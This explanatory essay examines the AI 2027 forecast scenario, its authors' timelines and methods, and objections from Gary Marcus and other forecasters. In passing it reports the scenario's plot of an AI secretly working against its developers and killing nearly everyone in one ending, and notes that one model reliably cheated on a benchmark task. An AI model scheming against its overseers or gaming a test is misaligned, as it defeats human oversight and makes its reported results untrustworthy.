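# Objections from deep learning skeptics and forecasters to the short timelines of AI 2027

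## What AI 2027 predicted and what its authors believed

*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), is a forecast written as a story. It follows a leading American AI company almost month by month from mid-2025 to the end of 2027, when the company's AI systems do its research and outperform people at every kind of mental work. In the autumn of 2027, researchers at the company find signs that its newest system is working against them, and the story splits into two endings. In one, the company races on and the AIs kill nearly everyone in 2030. In the other, the company slows down and humans stay in control. The authors recommend neither course and say their goal is to predict accurately.

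Five people wrote AI 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, worked on governance at OpenAI and left in 2024 because he thought the company was acting recklessly, according to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). He had published a similar scenario in 2021 that anticipated American limits on chip exports. Eli Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of a forecasting program at RAND. Thomas Larsen founded the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, and Romeo Dean was a computer science student at Harvard. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, rewrote the drafts to make them readable. Lifland said on the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that he wrote a first version in early 2024, more than a year before publication. The group, now called the AI Futures Project, also ran about 25 tabletop exercises and collected comments from more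 than 100 people.

AI 2027 reached a large audience. Yoshua Bengio, a founder of deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data), recommended it but cautioned that nobody has a crystal ball. Skeptics of deep learning, including the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, objected that today's language models are unreliable and that more computing power will not turn them into general intelligence. Forecasters objected to the dates. Prediction crowds and superforecasters expected advanced AI later, and FutureSearch, a forecasting company that had contributed to the authors' estimates, found the scenario far-fetched at the time.

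### Basic terms

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained first to predict text and then to follow instructions and do tasks. AI 2027 gives the example of a network early in its training that receives the words "Pleased to meet" and outputs "you". Scaling means improving such models with more computing power, data and training while keeping the basic method the same. Engineers count computing power in FLOP, which are single additions or multiplications. AI 2027 puts GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, at 3 × 10²³ FLOP and its successor GPT-4 at 2 × 10²⁵, nearly seventy times as much.

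A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact, such as a reference to a scholarly article that does not exist. Kokotajlo and colleagues suggest in a footnote that some hallucinations are more than accidents. In their account, human raters gave higher marks to answers with citations, so training pushed models to cite sources, and models invent a source when none exists.

METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, measured by the time a skilled human needs, that the model completes at a given success rate. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), the technical paper behind the story's dates, started from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model the company Anthropic had released that year. This means the model completed about 80% of the software tasks that take a skilled person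 15 minutes. METR found that requiring 80% success instead of 50% shortened the horizon about fivefold.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition, so a forecast of its arrival is hard to interpret unless the forecaster defines the term. Lifland uses it to mean, roughly, AI that is better than the best human at every task. In November 2023 Kokotajlo forecast when AI would be able to do 99% of the jobs that were fully remote at the time, and Lifland counts this among Kokotajlo's AGI forecasts. An intelligence explosion is rapid, self-reinforcing progress that happens because AI does the research that improves AI. For example, a system that doubles the speed of research brings its successor sooner, and the successor speeds up research again.

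Superforecasters are people whom researchers identified as highly accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments. Alexander describes Lifland as one. The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Repeated surveys can show changes that a single poll would miss, such as experts moving their estimate for a milestone from 2040 to 2037.

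### The dated steps

AI 2027 opens in mid-2025 with companies selling AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a computer as well as answering questions. A customer can ask one to order a burrito, but the agents fail so often that they are not widely used. The authors forecast that agents would score 65% on OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer tasks on which OpenAI's Operator agent had reached 38% and a typical skilled non-expert reaches 70%. They forecast 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software. The authors agreed with the skeptics that agents were starting out unreliable, but disagreed about how long that would last.

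In AI 2027, a fictional company called OpenBrain builds the world's largest datacenters in late 2025 and trains Agent-1, a model that is good at many things and best at helping with AI research. By early 2026, OpenBrain's algorithms improve 50% faster than they would without AI, meaning that a week of work produces as much progress as a week and a half would without it, including time spent waiting for experiments. Agent-1 still fails at long but simple tasks, such as playing a video game it has not played before, and AI 2027 compares it to a scatterbrained employee who does well under close management. In late 2026, OpenBrain sells a version of Agent-1 at a tenth of the price, and the job market for junior programmers is in turmoil.

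In January 2027 Agent-2 triples the speed of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress, and in February Chinese spies steal it. In March two breakthroughs in how models reason and learn give OpenBrain Agent-3, which automates coding. The company runs 200,000 copies, which AI 2027 equates to 50,000 copies of the best human coder working at thirty times normal speed. Algorithmic progress is only four times as fast as it would be without AI, because experiments still need chips and people still choose most of them. By June it is ten times as fast. AI 2027 estimates that overall progress is then about five times as fast, since roughly half of it comes from growth in computing power, which has not sped up. When Agent-4 arrives in September, algorithmic progress is fifty times as fast as it would be without AI.

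*AI 2027* attaches dates to four milestones along the way, for the ending in which the company races on:

| Milestone | Date in the story | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | Does the best human coder's job on AI research tasks, faster and cheaply enough to run many copies |
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | The same for all the mental work in AI research |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | Vastly better than the best human at AI research |
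| Artificial superintelligence | December 2027 | Much better than the best human at every mental task |

Superintelligence thus follows automated coding by nine months, which Lifland rounds to about a year. In his Astral Codex Ten launch post, *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander put superintelligence in early 2028.

The technical paper defines the first milestone, the superhuman coder, more strictly. A company reaches it when it can use 5% of its computing power to run thirty times as many agents as it has human research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks thirty times as fast as the company's best engineer. A company with 500 research engineers would need 15,000 such agents. The definition covers writing the code for an experiment but not deciding which experiment to run. A superhuman AI researcher does both. Given twenty promising ideas and enough chips to test three, it can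 pick the three most worth testing, a skill the authors call research taste. Roughly, a company would choose such an AI over a team of the best human researchers working without AI.

Later updates, such as *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), forecast the automated coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Unlike the definition of AI 2027's superhuman coder, this one does not specify a number of agents or a speed, so a date for one milestone does not carry over to the other.

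The authors were more confident in some steps than others. Up to the end of 2026, they mostly extended existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. From 2027, the forecast depends mainly on how AI affects AI research, and they thought progress from an AI that is a capable research engineer to one better than all humans might be up to five times slower or faster than in the story.

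### Mode and median

A single year in a title hides a spread of possibilities, and there are two common ways to boil the spread down. The mode is the single most likely year. The median is the date by which the forecaster gives the event a 50% chance. Suppose that someone in 2025 assigns these invented chances to the arrival of a superhuman coder:

| Year | Chance of arrival in that period | Chance of arrival by its end |
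|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5% | 5% |
| 2027 | 18% | 23% |
| 2028 | 14% | 37% |
| 2029 | 11% | 48% |
| 2030 | 9% | 57% |
| 2031–2035 | 20% | 77% |
| After 2035, or never | 23% | – |

The mode is 2027, because no other single year gets as much as 18%. The median is 2030, when the cumulative probability passes 50%. This person can truthfully call 2027 the most likely year and still think there is a 77% chance that it will end without a superhuman coder. The median is later than the mode because the distribution is lopsided, since an event that has not happened yet can come only a few years early but could come many decades late.

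The real forecasts have the same shape. Lifland's median for the superhuman coder was 2030, and his 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest and latest tenths of the probability, ran from 2026 to beyond 2050. The interval therefore started four years before the median and ended more than twenty years after it.

### The authors' dates in April 2025

Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028. Lifland's was 2031, one year after his median for the superhuman coder. Alexander wrote that his median for an intelligence explosion, and those of others on the team, fell in the later 2020s or early 2030s. The text that the user Manuel copied to the Effective Altruism Forum, with Kokotajlo's permission, puts the story's authors' medians for the superhuman coder between 2028 and 2030 and their modes between 2027 and 2028. Nikola Jurkovic, who worked on the technical paper but not on the story, had a median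 of 2028, and FutureSearch's forecasters had 2033.

| Forecaster | Event | Median | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | AGI | 2028 | |
| Lifland | AGI | 2031 | |
| Lifland | Superhuman coder | 2030 | 2026 to after 2050 |
| Jurkovic | Superhuman coder | 2028 | 2026 to 2040 |
| FutureSearch | Superhuman coder | 2033 | 2027 to after 2050 |

Some of these figures come from Lifland's recollection in January 2026, in the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, and they match the record from the time. *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders*, as he and Jurkovic first posted it, already gave 2030 as Lifland's forecast. Its table has no column for Kokotajlo, but he said publicly in February 2025 that his AGI median had moved to 2028 from 2027, where it had been since 2022. Alexander's launch post also gives 2028, though for the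 intelligence explosion, a slightly different event.

The team's forecasts varied widely. Kokotajlo and Lifland differed by three years on AGI, as did Lifland and FutureSearch on the superhuman coder. Schwarz explained FutureSearch's reasons for a later date in *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*. Lifland's own forecast was also later than his models' medians, which were 2027 for the simpler model and 2028 for the more detailed one. He added two or three years because he thought the models might be missing something. All the forecasts for the superhuman coder assumed no war or other large-scale catastrophe, no deliberate slowdown and no serious disruption to the chip supply, so any of those would push the date back further.

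*AI 2027* got its name because 2027 was Kokotajlo's median when the group began to write. By publication it was only his mode, but setting the story a year or two later would have taken a lot of work, and Alexander admitted that it "would be annoying to change". He suggested that readers think of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which means there was roughly a one in five chance that events would move at least that quickly. Lifland's forecast fits that description, since the story's date of March 2027 falls between the early end of his interval and his median.

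The launch post included all this. The scenario's site mentioned it in a footnote, and in November 2025 the authors added a note to the introduction saying that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat longer. By then Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians had moved later, and several newspapers then compared the old mode with the new medians. The AI Futures Project called this wrong but conceded that it had not displayed its old medians very prominently. If the invented forecaster above moves their median from 2030 to 2031, the forecast has moved by one year, but a headline comparing the new median with the old mode of 2027 will report a four-year delay.

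## Why the authors think current methods could be enough

AI 2027 argued that the language models of early 2025 mainly lacked one kind of skill, which they might gain from more training, and that AI good enough to do AI research would then find whatever else current methods were missing.

### Long tasks

Lifland recalled on AXRP that when the group began work in 2024, Kokotajlo's intuition was that models were already very good at everything except long tasks. Lifland calls the missing skill long-horizon agency. An AI that has it can break a large problem into parts, tell whether it is making progress and change its approach when it is stuck. Above all, it reliably notices and corrects its own mistakes.

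Learning to correct mistakes can greatly improve a model's success on long tasks, even without any added knowledge of the subject. To use invented numbers, suppose a model makes a mistake on 1% of steps, and any uncorrected mistake ruins the task. It completes a 10-step task about 90% of the time but a 100-step task only 37% of the time. If it learns to catch and repair nine out of ten mistakes, its success rate on the 100-step task rises to about 90%.

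Kokotajlo thought that companies had done little training aimed at this skill, so a few more orders of magnitude of it (each a tenfold increase) might be enough. *AI 2027* describes such training. OpenBrain pays people billions of dollars to record themselves solving long tasks. It also trains Agent-2 on a growing collection of video games, coding challenges and research problems, using reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to a good score. OpenBrain updates the model every day and never really finishes training it.

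Lifland expects skills such as planning and fixing errors to carry over from one task to another, because they help at many points in almost any long task. He thinks an AI would need to learn many separate skills to go from one-minute tasks to five-minute tasks, but few to go from tasks that take a person 100 years to tasks that take 500. He concluded that time horizons might eventually grow faster than exponentially, and critics have disputed how he built that idea into his models.

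METR's data gave the argument some support. The 50% time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, but about every three and a half months from 2024 on, and METR suggested that more agent training might explain the change. Lifland and Jurkovic warned that the faster rate was based on only a few data points. The trend also covered tasks that take minutes or hours, and going from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 15 minutes at 80% success to a working month of 160 hours would take more than nine further doublings.

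Lifland and Jurkovic also thought human experience of long tasks might be a poor guide, because models had so far relied more on knowledge and less on general reasoning than humans do. *A Bear Case*, an essay that predicts much slower progress, goes further, arguing that models are as bad at staying on target over a long task as they were in the days of GPT-3.5, OpenAI's model of 2022, and that larger stocks of memorized templates merely let them get a little further before they fail. Time horizons would rise for a while under both explanations, so METR's chart was not enough to decide between them in April 2025.

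### Why AI research comes first

In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) divide the work of improving AI software into choosing experiments and carrying them out. They expect AI to take over the second part first, because there is plenty of existing code to learn from and a computer can quickly check whether a program passes its tests. It is harder to check whether an experiment was worth running. The superhuman coder only has to carry out experiments.

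An AI company can therefore reach the first milestone with a system that has serious weaknesses elsewhere. AI 2027 also counts a change of paradigm, such as the move from game-playing agents to language models, as part of the algorithmic progress that AI speeds up, so the superintelligence at the end of the story need not be a language model. The timeline could hold even if skeptics are right that language models will never become generally intelligent, as long as those models are good enough to help build their replacement.

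An objection to language models thus delays the timeline only if the defect blocks automated coding or research. Suppose language models can never learn a new skill from a few examples, as people can. If they can still write and debug experiments, they speed up the search for a method that learns from less data, and the timeline holds. If the same weakness keeps them from navigating an unfamiliar codebase, the superhuman coder comes later. Similarly, a hallucinated function name does little harm when the program fails at once, but a false reading of an experiment could waste weeks. One of the writers in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* had swung between expecting superintelligence in years and in decades, and this argument persuaded them to lean more firmly toward years.

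Kokotajlo and Lifland gave probabilities for what might still separate a superhuman coder from a superhuman AI researcher. They also estimated how long humans would need to close each gap without AI help or more computing power:

| What the superhuman coder lacks | Chance | Human-only time |
|---|---|---|
| Little or nothing | 15% | None |
| Training exercises in research skills, at no greater computing cost | 25% | 2 years |
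| Training exercises that need much more computing power | 30% | About 5 years |
| A scientific advance, such as a way to learn from less data | 30% | About 5 years |

They guessed that a scientific obstacle would take years rather than decades to overcome because researchers had overcome similar ones before. Their example is the decade or so of work on game-playing AI that led from AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players, to EfficientZero, which learned to play from far less data. They also thought that most barriers to an automated researcher in 2027 would block the superhuman coder too. The 30% is therefore conditional on a superhuman coder already existing in March 2027. Someone who thinks that automated coding itself needs a scientific advance disagrees with an earlier step, which the table does not cover.

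Closing the gap would take humans about four years in most cases, but the authors' simulation gave a median of about four months. The difference comes from their estimates that a superhuman coder makes algorithmic progress five times as fast and a superhuman AI researcher twenty-five times as fast. They reached the fivefold figure, which they called "just a guess", by multiplying other guesses. For example, they thought fast coding would let a company concentrate its chips on the most important project, which might speed up research by a factor of 1.5 to 3, and that catching bugs early would add a factor of 1.2 to 2. Four years of research takes about ten months at a constant fivefold speed, but two years and eight months at one and a half times normal speed.

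The evidence for the figure of twenty-five was also thin. It included an informal poll of six AI safety researchers on how much they would slow down with a tenth of the computing power. It also included answers from eight of the authors' friends, current or former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, on how much faster a company would move if everyone were as good as its best researcher.

Steve Newman, a critic of the scenario, argued that any single step that AI cannot speed up would hold back the whole process. In a post answering critics of *AI 2027*, the authors endorsed a reply by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. Greenblatt wrote that a superhuman AI researcher is by definition better than people at every research task, so no slow human step remains, though a shortage of computing power for experiments could still matter a great deal. He acknowledged that his reply is weaker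 for the superhuman coder, but doubted that this would change the result much. Yet at the coder stage, people and AI would have to find whatever the superhuman researcher still lacks. In August 2026, the authors' *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* allowed for the time it takes to train a new model before a better method has any effect, which made very fast progress less likely.

Erdil and Barnett, writing for the research organization Epoch AI, argued that AI research needs such a broad set of abilities that AI might automate it only after most other work. Kokotajlo and Lifland agreed that it needs broad abilities but expected AI companies to automate their own research early, because they have the strongest incentive, easy access to the data, and work done entirely on computers. Coding was already among the jobs most exposed to automation in 2025, which supports Kokotajlo and Lifland on the first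 half of the research process but is weaker evidence about the choice of experiments.

### The benchmarks-and-gaps forecast

In 2024 Kokotajlo could not think of a benchmark that AI would fail to saturate by the end of 2027 if existing trends continued. A benchmark is saturated when AI scores so high on it that it can no longer measure progress. A system can saturate a benchmark and still be unable to do the job the benchmark imitates. In their main forecasting method, the authors try to estimate how long it will take AI to get from the first point to the second.

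They published the benchmarks-and-gaps method next to a simpler one that extends METR's time-horizon trend. They called benchmarks and gaps "the stronger informant of our views" and said they had added the time-horizon version late because it was easier to understand. Lifland also preferred to estimate the differences between a test and real work one by one. With the simpler method, he had to combine them all in a single number, the time horizon that a superhuman coder needs on METR's tasks. He put it at 10 years, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years, while Jurkovic put it at a month and a half.

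The forecast starts with RE-Bench, a set of METR tasks that resemble the daily work of engineers at AI companies, such as writing a script to train a model. Lifland and Jurkovic used five of its seven tasks. They dropped one because a model could succeed by luck and another because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated on it. Human experts had a median score of 0.66 after eight hours, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached about 0.6 when only the best of several attempts counted. The forecasters set saturation at 1.5, roughly the average score they would expect from the best human. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the record scores, assuming it would level off at around 2, and the curve reached saturation in 2026. They then used their judgment to widen the range of possible dates. Lifland's 80% interval ran from September 2025 to January 2031, and Jurkovic's from August 2025 to November 2026.

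Even then, they expected the AI to need substantial supervision on real eight-hour tasks. RE-Bench tasks come with an automatic score and require little familiarity with existing code. The forecasters listed the remaining gaps, arranged them so that each milestone was harder than the one before, and estimated how many months of progress each would take at the pace of 2024. The table gives their medians:

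| Gap | What AI must learn to do | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Month-long coding projects at 80% success | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Engineering complexity | Work in codebases of over 500,000 lines | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Feedback | Work from a vague description, without ready-made tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Parallel projects | Handle several codebases that interact | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
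| Specialization | Do an AI company's actual projects | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | Run 30 times as many agents as there are engineers, each 30 times as fast | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Other | Anything the list leaves out | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

For the time-horizon row, Lifland guessed that an AI at saturation would have an 80% time horizon of about two and a half hours and would need one of roughly 90 hours. That is about five doublings, which would take 15 months at three months each, the middle of his range. This is close to the 18 months his simulation produced.

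The last step turns these months into calendar time. AI speeds up research as it improves, so the later gaps go by faster. Lifland assumed that algorithmic progress would be 8.5 times as fast when the superhuman coder arrived, and Jurkovic assumed 5.5. They also halved the growth of computing power from 2029 and subtracted a few months because companies' internal models are ahead of their public ones. The median arrival date was December 2028 with Lifland's inputs and 2032 with FutureSearch's. In December 2025 the authors disclosed that a bug had raised the speed-up too early and shifted the model's median by about nine months. Their replacement, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model, largely because they now expected AI to help less before that point.

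### Evidence and judgment in April 2025

Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that the technical supplements turned the scenario from a "cool story" into a "research-backed debate contribution". In a disclaimer added in December 2025, the authors wrote more modestly that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment". Each description is accurate for different rows of the table.

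Lifland and Jurkovic had better data for time horizons and for cost and speed than for the other gaps. METR had measured the horizons. For cost, they could use Epoch AI's estimate that the price of a given level of performance fell by a median factor of 50 a year. At that rate, a thirtyfold fall takes a little over ten months. The medians for these two gaps add up to about 25 months for Lifland, 22 for Jurkovic and 26 for FutureSearch. For the other five gaps, the totals are about 18, 11 and 48 months, respectively. Adding medians gives only a rough total, but nearly all the disagreement between Lifland and FutureSearch is about the five gaps with weaker data.

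Feedback is the largest of these disputed gaps. METR had found that models did worse on messy tasks than on tidy ones. Jurkovic estimated that performance on messy tasks lagged by 15 months for tasks under an hour and by seven months for longer ones. He still allowed only three months for closing the gap, partly because he expected an AI that could handle very long projects to have closed much of it already. FutureSearch's forecasters allowed 18 months. They noted that AI agents consulted RE-Bench's automatic scoring 25 to 37 times an hour, against 3.4 times for human experts, and an AI that relies so heavily on instant scores may do much worse without them. Lifland allowed six months, and admitted that models' progress on easily checked tasks had repeatedly surprised him while their effect on real work had been smaller than he expected.

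The data on RE-Bench saturation were firmer. Schwarz wrote that FutureSearch roughly accepted the estimate, although he noted that METR's time horizons compare AI with competent people, not with the best engineers at a leading company.

Philip, who hosts the YouTube channel AI Explained, objected that specialist companies and top researchers hold private data that AI would need to become superhuman in their fields. This objection is stronger for law or medicine than for the superhuman coder, since an AI company already owns its code and the records of its experiments. Knowledge that researchers never write down would be harder to supply, and Lifland allowed less than two months for specialization.

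*Comments on AI 2027* objects more broadly to the method, arguing that people are bad at judging what a task requires and so discover new gaps once AI has crossed the old ones. A reply there conceded that people had once thought chess required general intelligence, but maintained that earlier benchmarks had more obviously fallen far short of superhuman coding. The forecast allows for such surprises in a row marked "Other", for which Lifland's 80% interval ran from one month to thirty. The later milestones were also hard to check because, as Lifland and Jurkovic noted, AI would have saturated all the relevant existing benchmarks by the time it crossed the gaps.

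## Gary Marcus's case: unreliable systems and missed promises

In his 2025 essay *The "AI 2027" Scenario*, Marcus disputed the prediction that agents would greatly help AI research by the end of that year. This step comes well before the starting point of AI 2027's main forecasting method, an AI that has already mastered the benchmarks. Marcus is an emeritus professor at New York University who sold an AI company to Uber, and he has made much the same criticisms of neural networks since 2001. He accepted the scenario's picture of error-prone agents in mid-2025, but thought each later step was less likely than the one before to happen by its stated date.

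### Agents and the errors of language models

An agent is a language model that can take actions, so Marcus expected agents to keep producing the hallucinations and "boneheaded errors" of the underlying models. In AI 2027, OpenBrain finishes training Agent-1 about six months after the stumbling agents appear. Marcus thought such systems would remain demonstrations in need of debugging for years.

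AI 2027 agreed that agents were unreliable, but it expected training on long tasks to teach models to catch their own mistakes. Marcus's prediction holds only if that training fails or takes much longer than expected. That could happen, because a language model checks its work with the same network that made the mistake, and may repeat the mistake. This is less of a problem in programming, where failed tests can expose errors the model missed. Marcus granted that models had improved considerably at mathematics and coding, where companies can generate practice problems and verify the answers by computer, but he doubted that the same technique would work in most other fields.

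Marcus also set a higher bar than the scenario does. He asked whether companies would have "resolved the tendency towards errors" by the end of 2025, and wrote that it would be astounding if agents were by then contributing "fundamentally new ideas to AI". Agent-1 meets neither standard. The scenario compares it to a scatterbrained employee who needs close management, yet it still speeds up OpenBrain's algorithmic progress by 50%.

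Ernest Davis, a computer scientist who often writes with Marcus, criticized another prediction for the end of 2025, that AI would have "PhD-level" knowledge of every field. In a passage Marcus quotes in a footnote, Davis wrote that many people who make such predictions have no idea what expertise is in any field "except, possibly, computer science". He added that AIs make some mistakes that people entirely ignorant of a field would avoid, and many that someone with only casual knowledge would avoid. This is a good reason not to treat exam scores as expertise. It has less effect on the date of the superhuman coder, which needs expertise only in computer science, the field where Davis allowed that forecasters might recognize it.

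### How much depends on Agent-1

Marcus wrote that if great research agents did not arrive by the end of 2025, everything later in the scenario would be delayed. By the scenario's own numbers, a late Agent-1 would by itself cause only a short delay. In a year without its help, OpenBrain would make 12 months of algorithmic progress instead of 18. Growth in computing power supplies about half of overall progress and would continue as before, so the company would lose about three months of overall progress.

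Later agents contribute much more, and each helps build the next. AI 2027's replacement model of December 2025 gave later dates largely because it assumed less early help from AI, which supports Marcus on this larger dependency.

Marcus also complained that the story never explains how OpenBrain builds its later agents. Agent-2, due in January 2027, never stops learning, which Marcus called a full solution to a difficult, longstanding problem. Agent-3 follows about three months later, with better memory and what the scenario calls neuralese recurrence, which lets a model reason in its own internal numbers instead of written words. Marcus pointed out that OpenAI had by then spent more than two years on GPT-5 without releasing it.

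This criticism is stronger for Agent-3 than for Agent-2. AI 2027 describes Agent-2's training in some detail, whereas for Agent-3 it names breakthroughs and gives them a date. Forecasters can extend a trend in test scores, but they can't use a trend to predict the month of an invention. Kokotajlo and his colleagues widened their uncertainty from 2027 on, which concedes part of the point.

### The record of delay

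Marcus called it inexcusable that a team of forecasters had failed to account for the AI field's history of broken promises, and he gave three examples. In 2023 people in the industry said they would solve hallucination within months, but models still hallucinated two years later. In 2012 they promised driverless cars for everyone by 2017, but by 2025 the cars were running in only about 10 of the world's 20,000 cities. In 2018 Google announced Duplex, a system for doing real-world tasks over the phone, and seven years later it still had not fully materialized, as Marcus and Davis had predicted.

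He repeated the argument in a keynote at the Royal Society in London in October 2025. According to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* (2026), he said that for a quarter of a century he had heard researchers promise to solve the problem "next year with a little bit more data".

The delay in driverless cars gives a crude way to adjust AI 2027's dates. Driverless cars were supposed to take five years, but after thirteen they were still in only a few cities, so they had already taken 2.6 times as long as promised. AI 2027 puts the superhuman coder 23 months after its publication. Multiplying that by 2.6 gives about five years, which moves the milestone to the spring of 2030 at the earliest. Lifland's own median was 2030, so the analogy alone gives no reason to expect a date much later than his. However, the true factor for driverless cars will be higher than 2.6 because the job is unfinished.

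The analogy also has weak points. A driverless car must be extremely reliable before anyone can use it, since a single error can kill, but a company can use a coding agent that often fails if its engineers can easily find the failures. Many of the promises came from companies with products to sell, while Kokotajlo had left OpenAI because he thought it reckless. Marcus also picked cases in which progress was slow, and a fair count would include predictions that came true on time or early.

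### Eight conditions at 5% each

Marcus objected that Kokotajlo and his colleagues had told one detailed story without estimating how likely it was. He compared its appeal to the Linda problem, an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky that showed how added detail makes a story more convincing even though it makes it less probable. Participants read a description of a politically committed woman, and most judged that she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

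To show how improbable the scenario was, Marcus supposed that it needed eight conditions to come true, that each had a 5% chance, and that they were independent, meaning that one coming true would not change the chances of the others. His examples include solving reliability, inventing neuralese recurrence, a specific set of political choices, and people going down without a fight. He does not list all eight. Multiplying the chances gives

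0.05⁸ ≈ 0.000000000039,

or about 4 in 100 billion. Marcus concluded that he was far more likely to be hit by an asteroid.

Marcus applied the number specifically to the darker of the two endings, in which AI replaces humanity with domesticated human-like creatures within a decade. Several of his conditions, such as the machines' motives and the absence of resistance, matter only after superhuman AI exists. A reader could therefore put the chance of that ending at zero and still expect a superhuman coder in 2027.

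The result also depends heavily on the 5%, which Marcus called generous without estimating the probability of any single condition. If each of the eight conditions has a 50% chance, the combined probability is 0.4%. At 80% each it is 17%, and at 90% it is 43%.

The assumption that the conditions are independent matters just as much. Reliable research agents would help researchers find better ways for models to learn and remember, and a company with such capable systems would be more tempted to trust them. The following table illustrates this with invented numbers and only four conditions. One column multiplies the probabilities as Marcus did. The other keeps his 5% for the first condition but gives each later condition a 50% chance if all those above it have come true.

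| Condition | Chance of everything so far, if independent | Chance of everything so far, if linked |
|---|---|---|
| Agents become reliable enough for AI research | 5% | 5% |
| Models learn continuously | 0.25% | 2.5% |
| Models gain good long-term memory | 0.0125% | 1.25% |
| AIs work against people and nobody stops them | 0.0006% | 0.6% |

Linking the conditions makes the whole chain about a thousand times more likely. The chance of reliable research agents is then the most important number in the table, because raising it from 5% to 25% makes every figure in the last column five times as high.

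Marcus wrote that a late step would push the timeline back and that a missing step would make the whole scenario fall apart, but his multiplication treats the two cases the same. If a scenario has four steps, each equally likely to happen on time or a year late, the chance that all four happen on time is only 1 in 16, yet the average delay is two years. The exact schedule can therefore be unlikely even if the outcome arrives not long afterwards, so Marcus's estimate that the scenario is wrong "by years if not decades" has to rest on his other arguments.

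The authors had used similar arithmetic. In their post on reactions to *AI 2027*, they discussed an alternative scenario in which a stock market crash, a war over Taiwan and public protest delay AI into the next decade. If each shock has a 30% chance, at least one will probably happen (the chance is 66% if they are independent), even though each is unlikely on its own. They gave this as one reason their median dates were later than the story's. They and Marcus agree that events would probably not follow the story on schedule, and Alexander had called it an 80th percentile fast scenario.

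### Concessions and replies

Marcus thought better of the technical paper behind the dates than of the story. He called it a thoughtful appendix with "a decent argument" that superhuman coding might arrive by 2027, though one that showed only that this could happen. He added that only one of the paper's three forecasters was even 50% confident that it would. Their overall forecasts were more cautious than he realized, since the earliest median, Jurkovic's, was 2028.

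Marcus highly doubted that AGI would arrive within three years but wrote that he could not "absolutely promise you it won't happen in 10". Ten years from his essay is 2035, four years after Lifland's median for AGI. The two men may have meant different things by AGI, and Marcus did not give a median. Even so, his essay does not rule out the dates Lifland thought most plausible. Marcus praised the authors' wish to shake people out of passivity, but he feared that stories of imminent superintelligence would help AI companies raise money and so speed up the race.

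The AI 2027 team's post on reactions does not mention Marcus, but it discusses similar points from others. Philip, the host of AI Explained, thought the forecast underestimated the distance between benchmark scores and real work. Lifland answered that the forecast estimates the size of those gaps, and that people could reasonably expect them to take longer to cross. Philip replied that a system with 80% reliability would be "shockingly unreliable for anything fully autonomous and truly transformative", citing cyberwarfare, where only 99% or more would do. His objection applies directly to the forecast, which uses an 80% success rate in defining month-long coding projects. The post does not answer the argument from missed promises.

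Marcus and Kokotajlo debated in person in *Three Red Lines We're About to Cross Toward AGI* (2025), a two-hour Machine Learning Street Talk recording published that June. They were joined by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and creates AI benchmarks. Kokotajlo gave 2028 as his median for AGI. Marcus argued that AI still had not solved the problems of cognition he had described in his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*, citing current models' inability to play chess reliably. They then argued about the superhuman coder and the comparison with driverless cars.

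A machine-generated summary of the recording, also titled *Three Red Lines We're About to Cross Toward AGI* (2025), quotes the speakers without naming them. One speaker, almost certainly Marcus, sees "some quantitative improvement but no principled solution to any of the gaps". Another, presumably Kokotajlo, answers that the benchmarks-and-gaps method allows for "all the stuff that you just mentioned". That method estimates how many months each gap will take to close, whereas Marcus thinks that more months of the same work will not close it. Their disagreement about dates follows from this, and estimates such as Lifland's six months for feedback will not persuade anyone who shares Marcus's view.

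### Marcus's position in 2026

By May 2026, METR had estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster whom Marcus considers usually sober, worried that the model had broken METR's chart because it could do nearly all the tasks on the test. Marcus replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that this was true only at a 50% success rate. At 80%, the model was still well below the test's upper limit, and METR had published no figures for 95% or 99%. He added that the tasks lasted a day or two at most, while software engineers may oversee projects that take months or years, and that the chart covered only software.

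Marcus acknowledged that the 80% curve has the same general shape as the 50% curve, only lower, so the effect of his objection on timelines can be roughly estimated. METR found a fivefold difference between the two horizons, which is about 2.3 doublings. If horizons double every seven months, the 80% horizon reaches a given length about 16 months after the 50% horizon does. If they double every three and a half months, the lag is about eight months. Requiring 80% reliability therefore delays the milestone by roughly a year, provided the ratio between the curves stays the same. The delay at 99% could be much longer, but nobody had the data to estimate it.

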